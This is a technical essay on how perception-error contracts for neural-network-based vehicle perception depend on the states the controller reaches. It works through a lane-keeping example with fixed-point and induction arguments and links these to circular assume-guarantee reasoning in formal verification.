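# Circular dependence between perception contracts and the states a controller reaches

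## How a perception error bound comes to depend on the controller that uses it

A perception contract limits the error in an autonomous machine's estimate of where it is, which the machine computes from camera images or other sensor data. Engineers use that limit to prove that a car will stay in its lane or that an aircraft will stay on its approach path. The estimate usually comes from a neural network. Engineers can't derive the limit from the network's design, so they measure it by comparing estimates with true values over some range of situations. The situations the machine will meet depend on how it steers, and it steers using the estimates. The proof of safe steering therefore relies on an error limit that holds only if the steering keeps the machine within the tested range. Whether this circular argument is valid depends on how the proof combines the two claims.

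### The parts of the loop

Take a car that follows its lane by camera. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe its motion at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. The *plant* is the physical car, represented by a rule f that takes the present state and a command and gives the next state. The *controller*, g, is the program that chooses the command: so much steering, so much brake. It does not receive the true state. It receives an estimate from the *perception module*, h, which comprises the camera, the learned model and any filters that clean up the output (some papers use the word "observer"). The *environment*, c, covers whatever else changes the picture, for instance lighting, fog and the type of road. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole arrangement in one line, here with c for the environment:

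xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, c)))

Read from the inside out, the equation describes a *closed loop* in which the state and environment determine the estimate, the estimate determines the command, and the command moves the car to a new state, where the camera takes its next picture.

The *reachable set* contains every state that the closed loop can visit from its allowed starting states. The loop is safe if this set lies inside R, the set of states that the safety requirement accepts. Engineers can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so they look for a larger, simpler set that contains it. This is often an *inductive invariant*, a set that contains the starting states and that no single step can leave. A car that starts inside such a set stays in it, and proving this requires checking only one step from every state in the set, rather than every future step. If the invariant lies inside R, the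 loop is safe.

The *perception error* is the difference between the estimate and the true value. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) replace the perception module with the true value plus this error, so the safety analysis needs a bound on the error but no model of the camera. They also point out that the size of the error varies with the state. Images blur at high speed, and the beams of a LiDAR (a laser range sensor) may reflect badly when the sensor faces its surroundings at certain angles. It therefore matters in which states engineers measure the error.

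### Why learned perception has no ready specification

Anyone can write down a specification for a sorting routine, and testers can check the routine against it, but a lane detector has no such specification. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, observe that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, although the requirement that the car stay between the lines is obvious. Even with a definition of a lane, a specification from image to output would have to state which images can arise at which positions. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, write that there is no known way to model mathematically which real-world images are possible from a given state.

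Tools that verify neural networks mostly prove that the output stays steady when an image changes slightly, which doesn't show that the output was right about the road. Image size has also been an obstacle. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues reported that the largest images they could find in a study that verified a network together with its control loop were black and white and 16 pixels square. LaneNet, the lane detector in their own study, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels.

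Perception contracts avoid this problem by leaving the image out. For each true state of the car, a contract gives the set of estimates allowed. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that network verifiers cannot prove such a contract, because it is not a rule about a network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can still test it wherever they have the true state to compare with the estimate. A simulator provides the true state directly, but a real vehicle needs extra instruments to measure it.

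### From abstractions to contracts

The idea began with Hsieh's group at the University of Illinois. In the 2021 paper, they replaced the perception module, for the safety proof, with a function M that returns a set of estimates for each true state x. The controller in this model may receive any estimate in the set. If M(x) contains the real estimate for every state and environment, the model car can do anything the real car can, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the real car.

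Hsieh and colleagues built M in two stages. They first divided the states into cells and, in each cell, fitted a line through LaneNet's actual outputs to give the centre of the set. An optimiser then enlarged the set around that centre as far as it could without admitting an estimate that would make the car break its invariant. The model car was therefore safe by construction, but LaneNet's outputs still had to be tested to see whether they fell inside the sets. The 2022 version reports at least 300 test images per cell, with more than 90% of the outputs inside the set in several cells of the finest grid. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the car is safe. They drew the test states uniformly, but the states a car reaches on the road may not be uniformly distributed. The test states also all lay within 1.2 metres of the centre line, while the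 lane's edges are 2 metres from it.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "perception contract" in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. Their contract accepts an estimate if the controller, acting on it, still keeps the system within its invariant. The allowed error can vary with the system's state, so a car pointing straight ahead in mid-lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. Their main theorem also has a weaker premise than the 2021 definition, since it requires perception to meet the contract only in *reachable* states.

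Requiring the error bound to hold only in reachable states is sensible, since no camera system works in every position a car could conceivably be in. But it makes the bound depend on the controller, because which states are reachable depends on both the controller and the perception errors the contract describes. The lane-tracking data of Astorga and colleagues suggest that this dependence matters. When the vehicle is at the edge of the road with its camera facing away from the lane centre, perception fails many times and the controller drives the vehicle off the road. Tests confined to the middle of the lane would not have found those failures.

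### The definition and its premise

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, made the dependence explicit by giving the contract three sets of its own. X₀ holds the starting states. V, which contains X₀, is the *validity region*, the states over which the engineers have compared perception with the contract. C holds the environments under consideration, for example a range of sun angles. (Li and colleagues use other letters.) A perception contract for these three sets is a map M from states to sets of estimates that meets two conditions:

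- *Conformance*: for every state x in V and every environment c in C, the real estimate h(x, c) lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the closed loop with M in place of the perception module, started anywhere in X₀, satisfies the requirement R whichever allowed estimate the controller receives at each step.

Conformance and correctness place opposing demands on the size of M(x). If M(x) contains every possible estimate, conformance is trivial, but correctness is hopeless because the controller might receive anything. Smaller sets make safety easier to prove, but the real module is then unlikely to conform. Miao and colleagues collected 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original perception led to a safety violation. They corrected the estimates during driving by running a contract backwards, from estimate to possible states. This preserved safety in 33 scenarios. They attributed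 the other 12 to imperfect conformance, because the contract did not fully cover the perception module's behavior.

The two conditions also range over different states. Conformance concerns V. Correctness concerns wherever the model loop may wander from X₀, and nothing in the definition keeps that inside V. Li and colleagues supply the missing link as a premise in their Proposition 1:

*Suppose V contains the reachable states of the real system, started in X₀ and run in the environments C. If M is a perception contract for X₀, V and C with requirement R, then the real system satisfies R.*

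Under the premise, the car always stays in V, where the engineers have established conformance, so its actual estimates are always ones that M allows and the correctness proof applies. Without the premise, the car may leave V, after which its estimates may lie outside M(x) and the proof no longer applies.

The premise is awkward because it concerns the reachable states of the real loop, which includes the real perception module. Li and colleagues have only black-box access to that module, so they can run it on examples but cannot derive its behaviour in advance. The main reason for wanting a proof is to learn which states the real loop reaches. They concede that the proposition "may seem circular", since it requires the reachable states to obtain the contract and then uses the contract to draw a conclusion about the reachable states. They reply that the first guess at V can be very crude,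 and they test this on a landing aircraft and a racing drone.

Miao and colleagues define the contract without a separate validity region, which hides the circular dependence. Conformance must hold over a chosen safe set, and correctness means that one step from anywhere in that set, on any allowed estimate, ends in the set again. Both conditions therefore cover the same states, but somebody has to choose the set beforehand and check perception across all of it.

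### A car that steers by half its estimated offset

A one-dimensional car is enough to show how a proof goes wrong when it ignores the premise. The car is x metres from the lane centre, positive to the left and negative to the right. At each step the camera estimates the offset as x + e, where e is the perception error, and the controller steers so as to remove half of the estimated offset. Wind and bumps add a disturbance w of at most 0.05 metres in either direction. The next offset is

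next x = x − 0.5(x + e) + w = 0.5x − 0.5e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05.

Suppose the true perception error e satisfies |e| ≤ 0.1 + 0.4|x|, and can be as large as that, where x is the car's offset from the centre of the lane in metres. The possible error therefore grows as the car moves away from the centre. The engineers do not know this formula, but they tested offsets up to 0.2 metres and the error never exceeded 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18 metres. They set the validity region to |x| ≤ 0.2 and wrote a contract that allows any estimate within 0.18 metres of the true offset. The perception system conforms to this contract throughout the validity region.

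The naive argument now takes 0.18 as the error bound, full stop. Half of 0.18 is 0.09, and with the disturbance added,

|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.5|x| + 0.14.

A car that starts at the centre can be up to 0.14 metres away from it after one step, 0.21 after two and 0.245 after three. This bound approaches 0.28 but never exceeds it, because 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.14 = 0.28. The strip |x| ≤ 0.28 is therefore an inductive invariant of the loop when the contract replaces the camera. The engineers conclude that the car will never be more than 0.28 metres from the centre.

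But the second step of the calculation goes outside the tested region. Between 0.2 and 0.28 metres, the calculation relies on an error bound that no one has measured, and the bound is false there, since the error can reach 0.212 at 0.28 metres. Correctness and conformance both hold over V, but Proposition 1 does not apply because the real car can leave V. If every error and disturbance pushes the car outwards by the maximum amount, the car is 0.1, then 0.17, then 0.219 metres from the centre. On the sixth step it passes 0.29 metres, outside the strip that was supposed to contain it.

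How far the tests fall short depends on the controller. If the same car has a gentler controller that removes a quarter of the estimated offset at each step, the same calculation with the same 0.18 gives a possible drift of 0.38 metres instead of 0.28. The camera, the network and the test results are unchanged, but the car spends time in places where the tests are less informative. Geng and colleagues take their error bounds from recorded runs under a known, fixed controller, so their measurements come from the places where that controller takes the car, and a different controller may take it elsewhere.

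The proof fails, but that does not make the car dangerous. In a lane 4 metres wide, 29 centimetres is a small deviation, and a corrected calculation that solves for the strip's width and the error bound together shows that the car stays within a strip. But a second car's network could work just as well up to 0.2 metres, then lose the lane markings at 0.25 and produce nonsense. The engineers' tests would give 0.18 for both cars, so both would be certified under the naive argument.

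## The dependence written as a fixed-point equation

The corrected calculation for the lane-keeping car has two unknowns, the width of the strip in which the car stays and the error bound over that strip, and each determines the other. Engineers can solve for both by treating one round of the argument as an operation on sets. They take a set of states, find the error bound over it, and work out where the car can go in one step under that bound. If the car can't leave the set, the set and the bound are consistent and the proof is sound.

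### An operator on sets of states

For a set S of states, let b(S) be the largest perception error at any state in S, in any environment in C:

b(S) = max |h(x, c) − x|, over all x in S and c in C.

The operator F takes S and returns another set:

F(S) = X₀ ∪ { f(x, g(x + e)) : x in S, |e| ≤ b(S) }.

F(S) contains the starting states and every state the loop can reach in one step from S if the error can take any value up to b(S). If wind or bumps also act on the car, F(S) includes the states reached under every allowed disturbance. The operator is deliberately conservative in that it allows the worst error found anywhere in S to occur at every state in S. F(S) therefore contains every state the real loop can reach in one step from S, and usually more.

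Nobody can measure b(S) exactly, because S contains infinitely many states, but an upper bound is enough. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) derives such a bound from the errors at the data points inside a local set of states, plus a margin for the gaps between the points. The margin depends on how densely the data cover the space and how fast the error can change from one state to the next. The method needs at least one data point in the set. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) instead assumes that the error stays below a constant inside a ball around the vehicle's operating point. A proof that uses this constant at every step must therefore also show that the vehicle stays inside the ball.

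F is *monotone*, meaning that if S ⊆ T, then F(S) ⊆ F(T). This holds because T contains every state in S, and the worst error over T is at least as large as the worst error over S, so a step can deviate at least as much. The set calculations that reachability software performs have the same property. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) notes that every set operation it uses preserves inclusion, and proves that a chain of such operations does too. A computed version of F built from these operations is therefore monotone if the error bound is.

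A set with F(S) = S is a fixed point of F. Knaster and Tarski proved in 1928 that a monotone operator on the subsets of a space has a least fixed point, which lies inside all the others, and a greatest one, which contains them all. The proof for the least fixed point uses closed sets, which the rest of the argument also needs. A set S is *closed* if F(S) ⊆ S, so that one step from S ends in S again (this is not the topological meaning of the word). Let L be the intersection of all closed sets.

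- L lies inside every closed set S, so F(L) ⊆ F(S) ⊆ S. Since this holds for every closed S, F(L) ⊆ L, and L is itself closed.
- Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is closed too. L lies inside every closed set, so L ⊆ F(L).

Together these give F(L) = L. Every other fixed point is closed and therefore contains L.

### Sets that the loop cannot leave

Closed sets matter because of the following theorem.

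*If F(S) ⊆ S, then the real loop, started anywhere in X₀ and run in environments from C, never leaves S.*

The proof is by induction on the time step. The starting state lies in X₀, which is part of F(S) and so part of S. Now suppose the state at step t lies in S. The actual perception error at that state is at most b(S), because b(S) bounds the error at every state in S. The next state therefore lies in F(S), and so in S. It follows that the state lies in S at every step, provided that each estimate depends only on the state and environment of its own step.

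This avoids circular reasoning, because the proof uses the error bound at a state only after showing that the state lies in the set where the bound holds. If S also lies inside R, the loop is safe.

The theorem requires only that S be closed, which is easier to achieve than F(S) = S. Engineers can guess a set, compute F of it, and check whether the result fits inside the guess. Kochdumper and Althoff use this kind of check in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) to compute the reachable sets of nonlinear systems. They replace the true dynamics with a simpler formula, which introduces an error that grows with the set of states the formula has to cover. They assume an error set, compute the reachable set under it, and then compute the error over that reachable set. If the computed error doesn't fit inside the assumed one, they enlarge the assumed set and repeat. *GPU-Parallel Linearization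 Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) puts error bounds and reachable sets into a single optimisation problem. Any solution that meets the constraints gives a set that contains the true reachable set, even if the solution isn't optimal.

For the lane-keeping car, the operator reduces to a formula for one number. Recall that the car removes half of its estimated offset at each step, that the disturbance is at most 0.05 metres, and that the perception error at offset x can be as large as 0.1 + 0.4|x|. Let the car now start anywhere within 0.2 metres of the centre. Over the strip |x| ≤ r the worst error is 0.1 + 0.4r, so the largest offset after one step is

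F(r) = 0.5r + 0.5(0.1 + 0.4r) + 0.05 = 0.7r + 0.1.

Here F(r) is the half-width of the strip that F returns, for any r from 0.2 upwards. Solving r = 0.7r + 0.1 gives r = 1/3, so a strip extending 1/3 metre on each side of the centre maps to itself. Every wider strip is closed.

The engineers in the earlier example tested only up to 0.2 metres. Since F(0.2) = 0.24, that strip is not closed. If they had tested another 14 centimetres on each side, up to 0.34 metres, they would have found a worst error of 0.236 metres and F(0.34) = 0.338. That strip would be closed, and the proof would go through.

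### Checking the contract's own reachable set

Engineers usually work with a contract M and a validity region V rather than with the operator F. Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues requires V to contain the reachable states of the real loop, which nobody knows in advance. A check on the contract loop, the model in which M replaces the perception module, can take the place of that premise:

*Suppose M conforms over V, and every state that the contract loop can reach from X₀ lies in V. Then the real loop visits only states that the contract loop can reach, and it never leaves V.*

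Both loops start in X₀. Suppose the real loop's state at step t is one that the contract loop could also reach at step t. That state lies in V, so M allows the real estimate there. The contract loop could therefore also reach the real loop's next state at step t + 1, and by induction the same holds at every step.

The proof in Li and colleagues' appendix contains almost the same induction. They first use the premise to place the real loop in V at all times, which gives conformance at every step, and then show that the real state stays inside the contract loop's reachable set. But the induction already places the real state in that reachable set before it uses conformance at step t. If the reachable set lies in V, conformance follows, and the assumption about the real loop is unnecessary.

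This helps in practice because engineers know every part of the contract loop. They have formulas for the plant and the controller, and they wrote M themselves. They can compute the loop's reachable set, or any larger set that contains it, and check that the result lies inside V. If they have tested perception at every state that the requirement R accepts, they can skip this check, because correctness keeps the contract loop inside R, and R then lies inside V. But that may mean testing far more than necessary. The lane-keeping car needs tests across only 0.34 metres on each side, while its lane extends to 2 metres.

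The check finds the mistake in the earlier proof at the second step, where the contract loop can reach 0.21 metres although V ends at 0.2. That figure is still right, because the car makes the two estimates that lead to it inside the tested strip, but every later figure is unsupported. By the fifth step the worst real offset is 0.277 metres, which exceeds the contract loop's limit of 0.271.

When the tests go up to 0.34 metres and the contract allows errors up to 0.236, the contract loop satisfies |next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.168, so its offsets never exceed 0.336 metres. These offsets are inside V, so the real car stays in V too.

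### Shrinking from above and growing from below

Guessing a closed set works for a car with one coordinate. For an aircraft with six or twelve coordinates, engineers would rather have a procedure, and the obvious one is to apply F repeatedly. They can start with a large region and use F to shrink it, or start with the initial states and use F to enlarge the set. The guarantees at intermediate steps are very different in the two cases.

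Suppose the region S₀ is known to contain every state the real loop visits. The worst error over S₀ then bounds every error that occurs in the real loop. Each state the loop visits is either a starting state or reached in one step from a state in S₀, so F(S₀) also contains every visited state. The same reasoning applies to F(F(S₀)) and so on, so engineers can stop after any number of rounds and still have a valid set.

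For the lane-keeping car, shrinking from the lane's edge gives

2, 1.5, 1.15, 0.905, …

The distance to 1/3 falls by 30% in each round, and after ten rounds the strip is 0.38 metres on each side. The car never leaves any of these strips, so an engineer who runs out of computing time at 1.15 metres still has a correct result, though a looser one than necessary.

The starting region needs some justification. Here, F(2) = 1.5, so the 2-metre strip is closed, and the theorem shows that it contains all the behaviour. A physical barrier or a limit on how far a vehicle can travel in the time available could also justify a region. If such a region is not closed, F may return some states outside it, which engineers can discard. The crude first guess at V that Li and colleagues recommend is a start from above in this sense. It must contain the real behaviour, but it can be much too large.

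Growing from the starting states gives

0.2, 0.24, 0.268, 0.288, …

None of these strips is closed. A car at the edge of the 0.268-metre strip can reach 0.288 metres at the next step, where its perception error may also be larger than anywhere inside the strip. Stopping at this strip because the changes had become small would repeat the mistake of the faulty proof.

If the growth stops, so that F(S) = S, the set S is closed and the theorem applies. S is also the least fixed point, because X₀ lies inside every closed set and monotonicity keeps each later set in the sequence inside every closed set too. The final set is therefore the smallest closed set, but the sets before it are not closed, so the theorem does not apply to them.

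The intermediate sets are still useful when the task is short. After n rounds, the set contains everything the real loop can reach in its first n steps, because each round adds the consequences of one more step. A proof about a landing that takes a fixed number of steps can stop after that many rounds. Geng and colleagues do this, with 90 steps in one case study and 50 in the other. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) takes the same approach to the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics with linear ones. That error depends on the reachable set and also enlarges it, but the paper calls the connection "not circular" because the reachable set at each step depends only on the error bounds of earlier steps.

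A proof for all time requires closure, but the lane-keeping car's strips approach 1/3 metre without reaching it. The remedy is to grow the strip for a few iterations, round it up to a slightly larger one, such as 0.34 metres, and check that F returns a strip no larger than that.

### No fixed point, or several

The fixed point belongs to the whole loop. Take the gentler controller, which removes a quarter of the estimated offset at each step, and leave the camera alone. The operator becomes

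F(r) = 0.75r + 0.25(0.1 + 0.4r) + 0.05 = 0.85r + 0.075,

and the fixed point moves from 1/3 to 0.5 metres. The worst perception error inside the strip rises from 0.233 to 0.3 metres, although nobody has touched the perception module. An engineer who took 0.233 from the first car's certificate and used it for the second would be wrong about the second car whenever it strayed past 1/3 metre.

Now give the car its original controller back, but let the error grow faster as the car leaves the centre, up to 0.1 + 1.2|x|. Then

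F(r) = 0.5r + 0.5(0.1 + 1.2r) + 0.05 = 1.1r + 0.1,

which is larger than r for every positive r. No bounded strip is closed. Growth from 0.2 metres gives 0.32, then 0.452, and never levels off. The Knaster–Tarski theorem still holds, since the set of all offsets is a fixed point, but it is useless for keeping a car in its lane. Whether a bounded strip exists depends here on whether the factor in front of r is below one. This is a simple case of the gain condition, under which Dean, Matni and colleagues, in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), prove that a vehicle stays in a set around its training data.

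A loop can also have several fixed points. Suppose the error follows the original formula, 0.1 + 0.4|x|, up to 1 metre from the centre. Beyond that the camera loses the lane markings, and the error can be as large as 3 metres. The operator now has two branches:

- For r up to 1, F(r) = 0.7r + 0.1, as before.
- For r above 1, the strip includes states where the camera fails, so b(S) = 3 and F(r) = 0.5r + 1.5 + 0.05 = 0.5r + 1.55.

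The strip of 1/3 metre is still closed, and so is every strip between 1/3 and 1 metre. A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre is as safe as it was before. But if the engineers start from a strip of 5 metres, to be sure of including everything, the strip shrinks to 4.05 metres, then 3.575, then 3.338, and converges to 3.1, the fixed point of the upper branch. All of these sets are valid, but none is small enough to prove that the car stays within 2 metres of the centre. Further rounds won't help, because 3.1 is the greatest fixed point within the starting strip.

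Both fixed points are self-consistent. In the small strip, the camera works because the car is near the centre, and this keeps the car there. The large strip also includes the case where the camera fails because the car is far from the centre, and this keeps the car far out. Starting within 0.2 metres of the centre rules out this second case, but a calculation that shrinks the strip from 5 metres does not use the car's starting position.

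### One bound for every state, or a bound for each

One way to give the starting states weight is to keep a separate error bound for each state. Let B(x) be a bound on the error at state x alone. Replacing b(S) by B(x) gives a more precise operator:

F_B(S) = X₀ ∪ { f(x, g(x + e)) : x in S, |e| ≤ B(x) }.

The closed-set theorem holds for F_B with the same proof. Under F, adding one bad state to S raises b(S), which enlarges the possible error at every other state in S. Under F_B, a bad state affects only the steps that begin there, so it has no effect if no steps from the starting states lead to it.

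For the car whose camera fails beyond 1 metre, let B(x) be 0.1 + 0.4|x| up to 1 metre and 3 beyond it. Starting from the strip of 0.2 metres, forward reachability gives 0.24, 0.268 and so on towards 1/3, as it does for the car with the reliable camera. These values stay well below 1 metre, so the calculation never uses the value 3. Rounding up to 0.34 metres and checking closure completes the proof.

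The detailed bound is not enough without the right direction, as the limits of the different calculations for this car show:

| Error bound | Shrinking from 5 m | Growing from 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| One bound, measured once over the 5 m region | 3.1 m | 3.1 m |
| One bound, recalculated for each new set | 3.1 m | 1/3 m |
| A separate bound for each state | 3.1 m | 1/3 m |

Shrinking the strip from 5 metres stops at 3.1 metres even with a separate error bound for each state, because the strip contains states beyond 1 metre, and from some of those the car can actually stay beyond 1 metre. Growing the strip from 0.2 metres fails only if the engineers use a single pessimistic error bound from the start, because an error of 3 metres can move the car out to 1.65 metres on its first step.

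In this example a single bound, recalculated for each new set, does as well as separate bounds because the error is largest at the edge of the strip, where the car is also in most danger. Separate bounds can do better when the error is largest elsewhere. For example, a reflective centre line might dazzle the camera, so that the error can reach 0.4 metres within 0.1 metres of the centre but never exceeds 0.1 metres elsewhere. With separate bounds, a car that starts within 0.1 metres of the centre can reach an offset of at most 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3 metres. A car that starts elsewhere in a 0.3-metre strip can reach at most 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25 metres, so the strip is closed. A single bound combines the error near the centre with the offset at the edge, which never occur together, and gives a strip of 0.5 metres.

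Geng and colleagues measured how this precision affects the reachable sets. One of their systems, Mountain Car, is a simulated car that estimates its position from images and must rock back and forth to climb a hill because its engine is weak. They divided the positions into regions, gave each region its own bound, and computed reachable sets that should hold with 95% probability. Going from two regions to seven reduced the total width of the reachable sets over the 90 steps from 9.845 to 4.360, and the width of the widest set from 0.456 to 0.115. It also increased the computation time from 116 hours to 256, because a reachable set that overlaps two regions splits into branches that the software must follow separately. The benefit was small for a model racing car with LiDAR, where going from four regions to nine reduced the total area of the reachable sets from 2.65 to 2.50 square metres.

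Finer regions also require a stricter confidence level for each bound. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the method, divides the permitted probability of failure equally among the regions. With a total of 5% and five regions, the bound in each region may fail in only 1% of runs. The stricter level raises each bound, which reduces the gain from separating good regions from bad ones.

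A single bound remains attractive because it is simple. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use one limit per estimated quantity over the whole state space. They argue that this loses no generality, since engineers can always make the limits large enough to contain every error that occurs in deployment, although larger limits make the result more pessimistic. But the size they need depends on which states the vehicle visits in deployment, and the fixed-point equation describes this dependence.

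In Lin and colleagues' taxiing example, a neural network estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the line for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues took the error limits from a test set of simulated runway images. They could verify the controller with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. With limits that covered 99.7%, the same controller failed verification, though controllers with other settings passed. A difference of two test errors in every ten thousand decided the result, and a single limit does not show where on the runway those errors occurred. The failure is a false alarm if they came from positions the aircraft never reaches, but a real warning if they came from positions along its normal path.

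The operator F therefore combines two separate questions, how large the error can be at a given state and which states the loop can reach. The map B(x) gives the maximum error at each state, and it depends on the camera, the network and the environment but not on the controller. Once B(x) is available, forward reachability can be used to calculate the reachable states from the plant, the controller and the starting states. An engineer who changes the controller should have to repeat only the reachability calculation.

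That division holds only if the measurements of B(x) don't depend on the controller. Geng and colleagues take their regional bounds, which resemble B(x), from recorded runs of the controller under test. If no run entered a region, they propose giving it the lowest bound among its neighbours. This barely weakens a guarantee about further runs of the same controller, which would seldom enter that region either. But a guarantee for a controller that does enter it would rely on a bound that was never measured there. Waite and colleagues also assume that the data come from the deployed controller, and they leave data from a different, exploratory controller to future work.

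## Why the order of events in time makes a circular argument sound

The closed-set theorem and the check on a contract's reachable set both rely on induction over time steps. Computer scientists developed this kind of proof, which they call *circular assume-guarantee reasoning*, for programs that depend on one another, and worked out when it fails. One proves that component A behaves well as long as component B does, proves the same for B with respect to A, and concludes that both behave well.

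*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) gives an early version of this argument for processes that communicate only through messages. It describes each process by a pair of assertions, much like the pre- and postconditions of an ordinary program. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) explains that such rules need care because each component's guarantee holds only if its environment behaves as assumed, and that environment includes the other components.

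### Two one-bit components

Suppose a component C outputs a bit c and a component D outputs a bit d. C copies d, and D copies c. If either bit is always 0, so is the other. Whether both are always 0 depends on when the copying happens.

Suppose each component copies the other's bit with no delay, as if two wires joined them. Then c = d and d = c at every moment. Both conditional claims are true, but the equations also hold if both bits are always 1, so it does not follow that both are always 0.

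Now suppose each component takes one step to copy, so that cₜ₊₁ = dₜ and dₜ₊₁ = cₜ. Both bits stay at 0 if they start there, but they also stay at 1 if they start at 1, so the argument needs a good initial value as well as a delay. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a pair of programs like this, with both bits initially 0, and explains why they stay at 0 with reasoning that applies to any such pair. Whichever component changed its output first would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, and the proof about that component rules this out.

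A sound rule therefore has to say that the guarantee outlasts the assumption. For two properties p and q, "q constrains p" means that at every step t, p holds if q held at all steps before t. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so p must hold at the start without any help. The rule is:

*If component A ensures that q constrains p, and component B ensures that p constrains q, then p and q both hold at every step when A and B run together.*

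To prove it, suppose that p or q fails at some step, and let k be the first such step. Both held at every step before k. Since q constrains p, p holds at k, and since p constrains q, q also holds at k, which contradicts the choice of k. The rule is a simple case of one that McMillan published in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999). Rushby checked the soundness of McMillan's rule with a theorem prover in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001).

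Abadi and Lamport build the delay into each component's specification by requiring its guarantee M to hold at least one step longer than its assumption E. The plain implication "if E, then M" would also allow a component to break M first, provided the environment broke E later. No real component could use that freedom, because it would have to predict what its environment would do.

Their Composition Theorem covers any number of components. It uses the *safety part* of a property, which is the strongest condition that the property implies and that can fail only at a definite moment. For a system with no outside environment, the theorem has two premises. First, the safety parts of all the guarantees must together imply every component's assumption. Second, the guarantees must together imply the requirement on the whole system, and the safety parts of the guarantees must together imply the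 safety part of that requirement. The system then meets the requirement.

### The camera in the circle

A camera does not fit the simple rule exactly, since the picture taken at step t shows the road from where the car is at step t. McMillan's full rule allows for this by letting the proof of a property at step t assume other properties at the same step, as long as these same-step assumptions never lead back to the property being proved. With finitely many properties, this means that every cycle of assumptions must include at least one assumption about an earlier step.

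For the car, the two properties are that its state lies in S and that the perception error is at most b(S). The error bound at step t follows from the state at step t, with no delay. The state at step t + 1 follows from the state and the error at step t, so no state depends on the estimate made from it. The cycle therefore contains one delay, and the good initial value comes from the starting states, which lie in S.

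A carelessly written model can leave out the delay. Suppose the controller also swivels the camera, and the model applies each command before the camera takes the picture for the same step. The estimate and the command then depend on each other. If the error is twice the command and the command is half the error, each is zero if the other is, but any other command also satisfies both equations when the error is twice as large. A real camera takes time to turn, so the estimate depends only on earlier commands. Once the model includes that time, an error that starts at zero stays at zero.

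Rushby's engineering example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time networks. Its computers need synchronised clocks to agree on which of them are members of the group, and they need to know the members to synchronise their clocks. But synchronisation in round t depends on membership in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2, so the dependence runs back to the start of operation and is not circular.

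### Properties that hold only eventually

The proof by first failure works only for *safety properties*, which fail at a definite step if they fail at all. "The bit is always 0" is a safety property, but "the bit is eventually 1" is not, because there is no step at which it first fails. Abadi and Lamport show the consequence with their two delayed bits, c and d. Each bit is eventually 1 if the other is, yet both start at 0 and stay there forever.

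The same mistake is possible with the car whose camera loses the lane markings beyond 1 metre, where the error can reach 3 metres. Two claims about it are true:

- If the error eventually stays at or below 0.5 metres, the car eventually comes within 1 metre of the centre and stays there.
- If the car eventually stays within 1 metre of the centre, the error eventually stays at or below 0.5 metres.

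A circular argument can show that a car inside the strip stays inside, but not that a car outside it returns. For example, a car 3 metres to the left will not steer at all if its camera keeps placing it at the centre. Showing that a car returns requires a further fact, such as that a second sensor works outside the strip.

McMillan's rule does handle some eventual properties, namely those of the form "at every step, p", where p may contain an "eventually". His example is a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction needs operands that other instructions produce, and those instructions need operands of their own. But each instruction enters the machine at least one step after the instructions that produce its operands. To prove that operands eventually arrive for an instruction that enters at step t, it is enough to assume that results eventually arrive for instructions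 that entered before t. The same argument fails for the two bits at step 0, because there is nothing yet to assume and neither component produces a 1 unaided.

### True claims that the rules miss

A sound rule, meaning one that never proves anything false, can still fail to prove a true claim. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000) shows this with two processes that each have a left and a right hand, with a token in every hand at the start. At each step, a process moves the token in its left hand to its right, and throws the one in its right hand to the other process's left. Both left hands therefore always hold a token. The simple rule can't prove this, because each left hand receives its token from the other process's right hand, and the claim doesn't cover right hands. The proof succeeds if the claim covers all four hands.

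Namjoshi and Trefler turn this repair into a general rule. To prove that g₁ and g₂ always hold, where g₁ concerns only process 1's variables and g₂ only process 2's, one chooses a helper property for each process, h₁ and h₂. Process 1 must ensure that "h₂ and g₂" constrains "h₁, and g₁ if h₂", and process 2 must ensure the same with the indices exchanged. The rule is sound and also complete, meaning that whenever the claim is true, some choice of helpers makes both premises true. Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to convert a circular proof into a non-circular one and back with moderate effort, so the circularity depends partly on how the proof is written.

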